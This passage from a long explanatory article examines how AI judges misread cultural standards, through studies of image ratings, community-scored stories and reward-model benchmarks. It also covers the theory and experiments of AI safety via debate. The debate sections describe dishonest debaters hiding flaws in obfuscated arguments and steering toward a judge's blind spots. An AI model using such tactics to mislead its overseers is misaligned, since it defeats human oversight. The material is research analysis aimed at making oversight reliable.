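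Cao and colleagues then calculated new weights from examples of the verdicts they wanted. Average agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a smaller test on four judges, 256 examples from each data source were enough to raise accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points. It is hard to imagine doing this to a human arbitrator, so the reply is right that an AI judge is easier to adjust. But the adjusted judges still disagreed with more than a quarter of the desired verdicts on average.

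The method also needs someone to supply the right verdicts. If the lender and borrower had agreed on one reading of the ban on riba, a jurist could mark 256 sample charges as allowed or forbidden, and the developer could adjust the judge to match. But they disagree about whether the ban should govern their contract. On that question they would mark the same samples in opposite ways, and the correction would move the judge towards whichever of them supplied the examples.

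## How well do AI judges match the people whose culture is being judged?

When developers use a reference pool of human raters to correct or check an AI judge, the result depends on who is in the pool.

### One set of pictures, two pools of raters

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a test called VOIR DIRE, named after the practice of questioning possible jurors about their biases. It contains 626 AI-generated pictures of food, clothing or buildings, half American and half Chinese. Each comes with a question asking for an opinion on a scale from 1 to 5. Convenience-store food is a typical subject, because Americans tend to associate it with low quality while people in mainland China often buy it as a fresh, reliable meal.

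Five American and five Chinese raters marked every picture. Each group was fairly consistent, with agreement of 0.86 among the Americans and 0.74 among the Chinese, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The correlation between the two groups' marks was −0.12, so the Americans' marks were almost no help in predicting the Chinese raters' marks. The groups' marks differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 on Chinese food. Both groups recognised the same pictures as American or Chinese, so they did not disagree about what the pictures showed.

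Lee and colleagues then gave the pictures to six AI models, three from American developers and three from Chinese ones. On average, the models' ratings differed from the American raters' by 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. This gap comes entirely from the Chinese pictures, since the models were closer to the American raters on the American ones.

| Pictures | Average error against US raters | Average error against Chinese raters |
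|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |

The American-built models leaned the same way, so simple home bias can't explain the lean. On Chinese pictures, their scores differed from the American raters' by 1.74 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.00. The figures for the Chinese-built models were 1.92 and 0.88. A model's country of origin changed the lean by only about 0.1 points, and the effect was not significant when the researchers measured correlations instead of errors. Parties who chose an AI judge by its developer's nationality, the way arbitral institutions choose tribunal presidents, would learn little about how it judges.

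The models looked more even-handed than either group of people. American raters scored the American pictures 2.2 points higher than the Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored the Chinese pictures 0.85 points higher. The models scored the American pictures only 0.16 points higher. Even so, their scores were not accurate by either group's standard.

### Judges that rarely give low marks

Lee and colleagues attribute the lean to two failures. The first, which they call a calibration failure, is that the models rarely used the bottom of the scale. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of marks were a 1 or a 2. The American raters gave 213 pictures an average of 2 or less, but the models scored those pictures 2 or less only 10% to 24% of the time.

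A judge like this will usually agree more with whichever pool is more generous. Suppose a judge gives a 4 to all of 100 pictures, and for each picture one pool says 4 and the other says 2. If the Chinese pool is more generous on 60 pictures, the judge's average error is 1.2 against the Americans and 0.8 against the Chinese. If the Americans are more generous on 60, the two figures swap, even though the judge gives the same scores and uses no information about either culture. Lee and colleagues chose many of their pictures because they divided the pools, and they caution that which pool the judge matches better depends on that choice.

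They call the second failure one of orientation, meaning that a model keeps defaulting to one culture's norms even when told not to. They told the models to answer as a typical American, then scored the answers on a scale where −1 is the Chinese raters' view and +1 is the American raters' view. On Chinese pictures, the average score was −0.35 across all the instructions they tried and −0.20 when the models were told to answer as Americans. Five of the six models stayed on the Chinese side of the midpoint.

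Showing the models five example pictures with scores from human raters made things worse. The average moved to between −0.40 and −0.44, with little difference between American and Chinese raters' scores. The models gave more 5s after seeing the examples, but no more 1s or 2s.

The evidence that the models also favour Chinese norms is weaker than the evidence that they give too few low marks. Even under the most effective American instructions, the models still gave low marks to only 22% to 27% of the pictures that the American raters disliked. On American pictures, the models were closer to the American raters, whereas a judge that favoured Chinese norms should have leaned towards the Chinese raters there too. A tendency to avoid low marks could explain much of the pattern without any cultural preference.

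That reluctance would still matter in a dispute. If a customer refuses to pay for a banquet because the food was poor, a judge that rarely calls anything poor will favour the caterer, whatever culture either comes from. It would matter less if the judge had to choose the better of two meals.

The study has only ten raters. All were aged 24 to 30 and familiar with both cultures, which probably made the American and Chinese raters more alike than random groups of Americans and Chinese would be. A smaller test with 60 real photographs showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

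### Nearly the same mark for everyone

AI judges can also miss large differences in quality between one community's stories and another's. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, studied 199 illustrated stories that AI models wrote about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities. Nineteen members of those communities scored each story from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted their own community, and five AI judges used the same scale. The table gives the range across the five judges.

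| Community | Members | Members' average score | Correlation between judges and members | Judges' average minus members' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 3 | 57.4 | 0.67 to 0.80 | +1 to +7 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 2 | 62.8 | 0.26 to 0.40 | −1 to +15 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 4 | 76.2 | 0.50 to 0.64 | −16 to −2 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 6 | 65.6 | 0.82 to 0.89 | −6 to +6 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 4 | 24.5 | 0.39 to 0.51 | +36 to +45 |

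The judges closely matched the Luo members, both in how they ranked the stories and in how high they scored them. They greatly overrated the Xichangana stories and underrated the Kikuyu ones. For two of the judges, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, this was apparently because they failed to detect that one set of stories was far better than the other, not because of bias for or against either community. Adding GPT-5.5's average error to the members' average score gives its own average score, which was between about 60 and 63 for every community. Kimi K2.6's was between about 58 and 63, while the members' averages ranged from 24.5 to 76.2.

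The members' complaints help explain the low Xichangana scores. One said nobody in their community would wear a hat to a medical appointment, because it is disrespectful. Another noticed that the Portuguese was fluent but used verb forms typical of Brazil. The Xichangana stories were the only ones in Portuguese, so the study can't separate the effect of the community from the effect of the language.

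Running the same judge again would not fix such errors. Ochieng and colleagues compared the passages that an AI judge and community members picked out as culturally important. The judge's choices overlapped much more across three runs (0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the choices of two members of the same community did (0.42). But the judge's choices matched the members' poorly, so its error was mostly systematic.

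### What locals notice

*JuICE* (2026) tested whether AI judges could find specific cultural and linguistic errors. Forty-four native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh looked for these errors in 1,050 AI-written answers. Some of the errors involve no false statement. A story set in Bangladesh might put its hero in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia might use the scent of jasmine to make a city seem pleasant, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals.

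The best judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors on the final list, and 46% of the passages it flagged were on the list, for a combined score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect. The 55% probably overstates the judge's ability, because earlier Google and OpenAI models had helped the researchers find errors for the list. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found on their own. The list also left out any error on which the human checkers disagreed, so some of the judges' apparent false alarms may have been real errors.

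Judges did best on language mistakes and false facts. They did worst when an answer left out something a local reader would consider essential, and the six best judges caught only 19% to 31% of those omissions. Outsiders have trouble seeing an omission because there is nothing on the page to object to. In the dispute over the ancestral field, a judge who doesn't know that certain relatives would normally have to consent would think the deed was complete, while someone from the family's tradition might notice at once that their consent is missing.

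*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a benchmark that tests reward models on ten cultures. For each question, a model must pick the culturally appropriate answer from four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 76.5%. Models did best on safety, such as avoiding toxic language, and worst on values.

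Even 76.5% may overstate how well these models understand culture. Zhang and colleagues produced the wrong answers by giving AI models background material from the wrong culture, so a judge can often pick the right answer by spotting the foreign material. That is easier than weighing two positions from the same culture.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models' scores depended on cultural content or on labels and wording. They changed the answers to 300 questions from Arabic, Chinese and Spanish in two ways. Some changes altered the cultural content but kept the label. For example, an answer might still mention a Chinese custom but describe it wrongly. Other changes kept the content but removed the label, rephrased the sentences or translated them. A good judge's score should change a lot after the first kind of change and little after the second. The best models behaved this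 way, but weaker ones did the opposite.

In another test, researchers translated the same answers into ten languages and had reward models score each version against the original question. Every model's scores varied with the language, and some models favoured English. If the lender filed in English and the borrower in Arabic, a judge that favoured English might score the borrower's argument lower than an exact English translation of it.

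### Judging AI conduct in twelve countries

People in different countries may also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour by an AI system. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 raters, five in each of 12 countries, to judge short scenes in which an AI system might have shown a fault such as political bias, stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. In one scene, a user believes in *usog*, a Filipino folk belief that a visitor can make a child ill. The AI system rejects the belief but agrees to help keep a log of visits and symptoms for a doctor. Raters had to say whether the system had encouraged a delusion fully, partly or not at all.

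The scenes tested 11 questions about how to define such faults. Only one question got the same majority answer in all 12 countries. For example, raters in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than raters elsewhere.

This result is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it sounds. Each country's answer to a question rested on about 15 ratings. Suppose 60% of people in every country would answer yes and 40% no. If the ratings were independent, a country's majority would still be no about 21% of the time, and all 12 majorities would be yes only about 6% of the time. With a 70–30 split, all 12 would be yes about 54% of the time. An AI model also rewrote the scenes to suit each country, so people in different countries did not judge exactly the same conduct.

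Ayad and colleagues then had AI models hold longer conversations, and an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored them for each fault from 1 to 10. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 for political bias when the test specified no culture and 2.7 when it specified one of the 12 countries. The model would therefore seem strongly biased to a developer who ran only the first test and hardly biased to one who ran only the second.

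It is unclear from the scores why they differ. Tests that specified no country tended to cover American arguments between conservatives and progressives, while those set in non-Western countries covered religion and colonial history. Claude may be more careful with those subjects, or the AI judge may be worse at recognising bias about them. The researchers compared the judge with human raters on the short scenes but not on these conversations. The gap between these scores was also the largest among 78 combinations of model and fault. In 50 of them, specifying a country changed the average by less than one point.

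### When insiders disagree

Raters within a country often disagreed too. Their agreement ranged from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ayad and colleagues compared four AI judges with the raters, and all four matched the raters best in the countries where the raters agreed most with one another.

How often a judge agrees with insiders depends partly on how divided the insiders are. If 60% of them answer yes and 40% answer no, a judge who says yes will agree with a randomly chosen insider 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen insiders will agree with each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A judge can match insiders better than they match one another just by giving the most common answer, without understanding why anyone gives it.

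A similar limit applies to scores. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores (1 if they contain no random error), the reliability of the average of *k* raters is approximately

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Even a judge who knew the community's underlying view perfectly would be expected to correlate with its members' average rating at only about √*R*. For the Xichangana members, *r* was 0.33 and *k* was 4, so *R* is about 0.66 and the limit is about 0.81, but the AI judges reached only 0.39 to 0.51. For the AmaXhosa members, the limit is about 0.88, and the judges reached 0.26 to 0.40. Disagreement among members therefore explains only part of the judges' poor results.

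Disagreement among the four members explains even less of the inflated Xichangana scores, because they agreed that the stories were bad and differed over how bad each one was. Their agreement figure is low partly because nearly all their scores were low, which left little variation between stories for them to agree on.

With 20 Xichangana members as consistent as these four, the limit would rise to about 0.95. But adding raters helps only if their disagreement is random. Suppose half of 100 Islamic jurists would let the lender keep nothing of the $1,500 late charge and half would let it keep $700. Their average, $350, would be very stable, but no jurist would support it, and a judge trained to match it would be wrong according to every school.

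### Training a judge in local standards

The simplest fix is to tell the judge what to look for. *JuICE* gave one AI judge definitions and examples of each kind of cultural error. The judge caught more errors but also raised more false alarms, so its overall score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When the examples included only language mistakes and false facts, the judge got worse at finding most of the subtler kinds of error.

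Retraining has produced larger gains. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, 2026) use a general reward model's scores to filter and weight the preferences of a smaller community, so that the new model learns mainly from the preferences that make the community distinctive. This method, SCPO, improved accuracy by up to 7 points on two datasets covering seven countries. However, in the examples the researchers examined, the preferences given extra weight were often about tone, style or depth of explanation. A judge trained this way could therefore learn how a community likes answers to be written without learning what its members think is right.

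Zhang and colleagues tried to teach the reasoning as well. Their method, Think-as-Locals, trains a judge to write down the standards a local person would apply and then choose between two answers. The judge gains a point for the right choice and loses one for the wrong one. It gains more if the standards it wrote raise the probability of the right choice, which discourages standards irrelevant to the decision.

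This training raised a small model's accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB from 62.6% to 78.8%, and a larger model's from 71.4% to 84.3%. The models also improved on a general test, unlike the reward models that Li and colleagues adjusted. After training, the models responded more to cultural content and less to labels and wording.

The local standards may not account for most of the gain. Another reasoning judge of the same size as the smaller model reached 75.5% after the researchers retrained it in a comparable way. The remaining advantage of about three points is a better estimate of what their method added. Some of the training examples were also the researchers' own, so the results do not show how well the trained judges would handle an unfamiliar dispute.

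Other researchers have trained chatbots directly. *CARE*, by Guo, Naous and colleagues, collected human judgments of answers to 3,490 culturally specific questions and found that training on a modest number of high-quality ratings from native raters made several models more culturally aware. *CultureRL* describes a way to turn World Values Survey answers into a collection of norms and retrieve the relevant one during training. A survey is a reasonable guide to common views in a country, but the people in a dispute may not hold those views. A judge trained on a country's typical answers could misjudge a strict believer from that country as badly as a foreign judge would.

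### Are insiders the right standard?

All of these repairs move a judge's answers closer to some group's, which makes the judge more accurate only if that group is the right one to ask. For the African stories, community members are nearly always the right people to ask, because the question was whether a story fitted their community's life, and they know that best. In the riba dispute, jurists from a school that both parties had accepted would have similar authority over whether a charge was forbidden, but not over whether the ban should govern the contract.

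A country's majority may be the wrong group to compare an AI judge against when the judge is rating AI conduct. If most people there see nothing wrong with a stereotype about a minority, a judge that matches the majority will accept it too. Members of that minority also belong to the culture, but their ratings will rarely change the result.

Nobody has the last word on whether a convenience-store meal looks good, and Lee and colleagues warn against using their data to decide which culture is correct. Nor can any judge fully match two pools that disagree. If the American raters give a picture the mark *u*, the Chinese raters give it *c* and the judge gives it *j*, then

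|*j* − *u*| + |*j* − *c*| ≥ |*u* − *c*|.

The Chinese and American rater pools were 1.77 points apart on average, so a judge's average errors against the two must add up to at least 1.77. For the six AI models they added up to about 2.40, so even an ideal judge could remove only about a quarter of the total. A judge that always chose the midpoint would miss each pool by about 0.89 points, while one that copied the Chinese raters exactly would miss only the Americans, by 1.77. Both judges would have the same total error, so choosing between them requires some other reason, such as whether the parties had agreed to split their differences.

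## What does the theory of AI debate require of the judge?

A judge from outside a family's tradition may not know that certain relatives have to consent before anyone sells ancestral land. That ignorance matters less if the family has a good advocate, who will point out that the consent is missing. AI debate relies on the same kind of correction, because each of the two AI debaters gains by exposing the other's errors and omissions. The judge can then know very little about the subject but still has to get some things right, and a judge who shares neither party's values may get those things wrong.

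### From a large question to a small one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two debaters see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

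"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They follow one line of argument, rather than listing everything in favour of each place, until neither expects to change the judge's mind again. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Two skilled debaters should end up on the point that decides the question.

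Counting prime numbers shows the narrowing more exactly. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says 95 below 500, which is correct, and 74 above, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits its 74 into 37 and 37, but the second figure should be 36. If Bob keeps challenging the half with the error, after about ten rounds Alice is defending a claim about a single number, for instance that 871 is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 871 is 13 × 67.

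Irving and colleagues described the power of this method in the language of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge who can check things quickly but not search through many possibilities. Alone, the judge can answer only questions that *H*(*q*) settles directly. With one adviser, the judge can learn whether some supporting statement *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true. With two debaters, the test is

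there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true.

Each further round of debate adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions a judge can settle. With enough rounds and perfect debaters, a fast judge can get the right answer to any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in Go if the number of turns is limited. "AI safety via debate" offers this result only as an analogy for debates before human judges. With human judges, the method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which, according to the paper, only experiments can settle.

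Debate can require very little work from the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of information a judge has to inspect. In one of their methods, Alice writes out every step of a long calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. They estimated that the judge would have to inspect around 20 bits for a problem with a million bits of input. They left open how questions about human values would change the count. Because the judge checks only one step, a mistake there can reverse the result.

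### The judge at the end of every branch

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described debate as a shortcut for a much larger procedure, in which a human judge would rule at the end of every possible line of argument and counterargument. With ten possible choices for each of five statements, the judge would have to rule 100,000 times, whereas a debate needs only one ruling, at the end of the line the debaters chose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence of which moves were best.

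To trust a debate, then, we need it to give nearly the same answer as *M*(*H*), the answer that *M* produces with *H* as judge, and we need that answer to be safe to act on. Skilled debaters help with the first condition but may do nothing for the second, because if *H* misjudges every end point of a certain kind, a debate that matches *M*(*H*) will reproduce the mistake.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by *H* to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They suggest testing judges on mathematics, where researchers know the answers, but warn that the results may not hold for other subjects. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of their argument, even though they limit the argument to AI research and exclude questions involving value judgements. A dispute between two value traditions may consist mostly of such questions.

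Mathematical work on debate usually avoids the problem of differing values by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. The judge is an "oracle", a box that takes in a question and returns an answer. If the oracle is a career lender, a theorem about debate guarantees at most the answer this lender would reach after hearing every argument. The theorem is equally valid if the oracle is a Hanbali jurist, with the jurist's answer in place of the lender's, so it gives the parties no reason to prefer either judge.

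Another model, from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), describes the judge in more detail but makes equally generous assumptions. Each side reveals facts about the world one at a time. The judge starts with the right probabilities and updates them correctly on each new fact, but will consider only a limited number of facts. Real judges may start with the wrong beliefs, and experimenters have begun to test this case. Kovařík and Carey also note that on some questions, such as which of two immigration policies is better for society, misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win.

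### Arguments that depend on every step

Later protocols (sets of rules for a debate) require more of the judge because of a trick called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard sub-claims, at least one of which is false. Both debaters may know there is a flaw somewhere, but neither can find it, so the honest one can't point it out to the judge.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the debaters' jobs to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden a flaw that even she cannot locate, Bob can give her sub-claims low probabilities, and she will not be able to show that any of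 those probabilities is unreasonable.

However, Alice also loses with some true arguments. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims don't change the conclusion much. The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable when each step depends on imprecise human judgement.

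In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is unstable, meaning too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be bad. Bob then has about a one in four chance of finding a bad paper with each random pick, and about a 94% chance over ten independent picks. If she says that exactly 50 do, a single bad paper would defeat her argument, but Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can win by showing that her argument is too fragile, without finding the bad paper.

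*How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a related paper on checking a single AI system, considers procedures whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. Its reason is also that people make mistakes.

Stability protects well against scattered mistakes, but not against a judge who makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose the family brings 20 witnesses who heard the grandfather say he was only lending the field, and needs the judge to believe 11 of them. This argument looks stable, since the family could lose nine witnesses and still win. But a judge who distrusts all spoken evidence will discount all 20.

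### Wrong in places that nobody can identify

Irving suggested a way to handle systematic errors in 2025. He assumed that the judge is not wrong too often, but that nobody knows where the errors are. If *μ* is a distribution over questions (how often each one comes up), the assumption is that

the probability that *H* is wrong about a question drawn from *μ* is at most *ε*.

Alice tries to show that a statement is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob can also mark a set of questions and replace *H*'s answers to them with his own. His marked questions must also make up at most a fraction *ε* of *μ*. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that survives every set of errors of that size.

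The judge's errors make up at most *ε* of the questions, so Bob could have marked exactly those questions and replaced each wrong answer with the right one. If Alice wins however Bob uses this power, she would also have won before a judge with no errors. Nobody has to find the errors for this argument to work, but *M* must be safe with an error-free judge, and *ε* must be large enough to cover the judge's actual errors.

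The rule is also severe. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common questions and *ε* is 2%, so Bob can mark 200. If he chooses them after hearing Alice's claim, he can use them all on questions that matter to it. An argument with three necessary steps fails as soon as he overwrites one. If Alice has separate lines of support, each sufficient on its own and each ending on a different question, she needs at least 201 of them, and most true claims about a family's field don't have that many independent proofs.

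### A judge who is right 98% of the time

Irving wrote about human error in general, not about value traditions. Applying his model to a judge who does not share a party's values is an inference, and it makes sense only where the parties have agreed on a standard by which an answer can be wrong.

Suppose a family and a company have agreed that the family's custom governs their dispute. Out of 10,000 questions that might come up in property cases, the judge answers 9,800 correctly. The other 200 concern what ancestral land means to the people who live on it. The judge gets all of these wrong, because the judge sees land only as something to buy and sell. An examiner who picked questions at random from the 10,000 would find an error rate of about 2%, which most people would consider excellent.

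The company's debater does best on the 200 questions the judge gets wrong, so it will steer towards them rather than draw questions evenly. If half the debates end on one of those questions, the judge errs in half the debates, 25 times the error rate in the examination. The debater need not be dishonest to do this, since advocates normally argue towards the point where the judge is most sympathetic.

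Irving saw that his rule depends on which questions *μ* describes. If *μ* describes the questions people normally meet, Bob can mark all 200 of the judge's weak spots within his 2% limit, however often debates end on them. But he can also mark any number of strange questions that people almost never meet, because together they hardly count towards the limit. Alice would then have trouble proving anything unfamiliar.

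If *μ* describes the questions on which debates actually end, developers can at least measure it by watching the trained debaters. But the assumption about the judge is then false, because the error rate on those questions is 50%. Bob's 2% allowance also covers fewer questions. If half the debates are spread evenly over the 200 questions, each question accounts for 0.25% of all debates, so the allowance covers only eight questions.

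A 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues provides some evidence that errors do gather in this way. Two programs argued about which digit was in a picture, and a third program judged from six pixels. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9% with debate. But the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's mistakes with random pixels had been more scattered. It was particularly easy to persuade the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute the pattern to a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a gap in the digit.

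More recent work raises the same concern about human judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI systems against human review, the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers are unlikely to catch. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies can give one debater an advantage with human judges, including in debates with known correct answers.

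### Can anyone measure *ε*?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI and philosophy, asked Irving how anyone would choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions about judges that experiments could check. Dai objected that many of the questions people would want to ask have no known right answers to check the judge's answers against.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. Comparing the judge's answers with the team's then gives some idea of *ε*, provided the researchers also know *μ*. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on the task they need it for, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this was not a wonderful solution.

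The comparison with experts is a reasonable answer for facts and for the rules of a tradition. Ten specialists in land custom, given a month, would probably know better than a judge with an afternoon which relatives had to consent. The comparison works less well for how much ancestral status should matter, because experts from the judge's own tradition would share the judge's view, and experts from the family's would share the family's. Tuning *ε* by results has a different weakness, because it finds how much distrust of the judge developers can build in before results suffer, which may not be how much the judge deserves.

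Dai worried more broadly that debates would push judges into questions they had never considered, where people need slow philosophical thought and easily accept bad arguments. Irving replied that physicists could see where Newton's theory had been tested, and where it started to fail, long before they had a replacement. Debaters might likewise show that a question lies outside the range where the judge is reliable, even if no one can give the right answer. The system would then decline to answer. That may be acceptable for a research assistant, but when two parties claim the same piece of land, someone still has to decide who gets it.

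### Premises and weights

A debate can give an outside judge many of the premises that an insider would already have. These include facts (whether the elders were in the room), consequences (whether the company will build over the graves) and the content of a tradition's rules (who has to consent to a sale). None of these depends on the judge's own values. If one debater misstates the rule about consent, the other can produce the text or call someone who knows the custom.

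The judge need not understand every term. Irving and colleagues describe a debate over a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. A judge who knows only basic mathematics can still check that one statement follows from three others that both debaters accept. Similarly, a judge who has never heard of riba can follow an argument that a certain authority forbids charges for delay on debts, that a particular fee is such a charge, and that the authority therefore forbids the fee. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy that a judge who does not understand the words might miss a hidden flaw, but the other debater has every reason to look for one.

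The judge supplies the weight of each premise, which is how much it counts in the decision. Suppose the signed deed counts for 3 points in the company's favour. The family's claim that the land is ancestral counts for *w* × *p* points, where *w* is the weight the judge gives to ancestral land and *p* is how far the family has proved the claim. Before the debate the judge thinks the claim is half proved, and by the end the judge is certain of it.

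| Weight on ancestral land | Family's points before the debate | Family's points after it | Winner after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 4 | 2 | 4 | Family |
| *w* = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Company |
| *w* = 0 | 0 | 0 | Company |

The debate works as it should in all three rows, since every judge ends up certain that the land is ancestral. But it changes the verdict only for the judge who already cared enough about that, and at *w* = 0 no amount of proof can affect the verdict.

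A debater can try to change the weight by connecting it to something the judge already values. If the judge cares about promises, the family's debater can argue that each generation promised the last to keep the land. The debater can also ask whether the judge would let a company buy a cemetery in the judge's own town. Such arguments sometimes persuade people, but each starts from another weight, such as the importance of promises, and they will not persuade a judge who has no suitable weight to start from. Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could talk people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments" and suggested testing whether adding a second or third step reduces bias.

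The debaters could also argue that the question has no clear answer. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who justifies admitting ignorance, for example by showing that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. A debater in the land case could argue that no common standard ranks the deed against the ancestors. This would probably appeal most to a judge who cared about both, because a judge with *w* = 0 would not find the comparison difficult.

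### Who has to prove the case

If the company has to prove its case, the *ε* rule would stop it from winning merely because the judge gives ancestral land no weight. The family's debater, in Bob's role, could mark the questions about ancestral land and write in the family's answers. The company would then need an argument that also holds under those answers, such as proof that the right relatives consented.

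If the family has to prove that the sale was invalid, the same rule works against it. The company's debater marks the same questions, and the family loses any argument that depends on them, even before a judge who shares its tradition. It could still win by proving that the grandfather only lent the field, which would matter in both traditions. The rule therefore favors arguments that count in both traditions, and it is hard on a party that has to prove its case when its only good argument comes from its own tradition.

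In AI safety there is a good reason to put the burden of proof on Alice. If she is an AI system claiming that its work is sound, rejecting a true claim wastes some effort, while accepting a false one could be dangerous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the loss of true but unstable arguments as erring on the side of safety. Between two litigants there may be no safe side. If the family bears the burden and fails to prove its case, the company keeps the field, and if the company bears it and fails, the family does. Whoever assigns the burden may therefore decide the dispute before the debate begins.

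## Can a debate correct a judge who starts from the wrong beliefs?

Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether true answers have an advantage in debates judged by humans. Most researchers compare judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy after a consultancy, where, in most studies, the adviser's answer is right about half the time. Some now also record what the judge believed at the start.

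### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, and the researchers took the right answers from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific papers. In each debate, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. They debated for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them.

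| Judges | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven percentage points. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse, mainly because those who started with the right answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Sceptics kept it 60.9% of the time, perhaps because people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident adviser. Among sceptics, debate beat consultancy by less than five points, a gap that could be due to chance.

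The sceptics started only about two to four points less accurate than the mainstream judges. Their general beliefs apparently had little effect on how they answered these claims, so the experiment is weak evidence that debate can correct mistakes caused by a belief. Debate was better at protecting right answers than at fixing wrong ones. Judges who began highly confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one in a third of debates, no more often than in consultancy.

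### Judges who were wrong about science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, linked beliefs to answers more closely. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and then ten pairs of specific statements, with one statement in each pair fitting the true general statement and the other fitting the false one. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States spent the 1970s researching supersonic passenger flight and then gave up. In fact, the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

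The study had 507 human participants, who each took part in only one session. The researchers asked each person to choose between the two general statements and aimed for roughly equal numbers of people who were right and wrong. They did not try to give anyone false beliefs. Participants then chose between two specific statements, and many of them read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy made three speeches of up to 100 words.

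In the main result, 92 people answered a specific question before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

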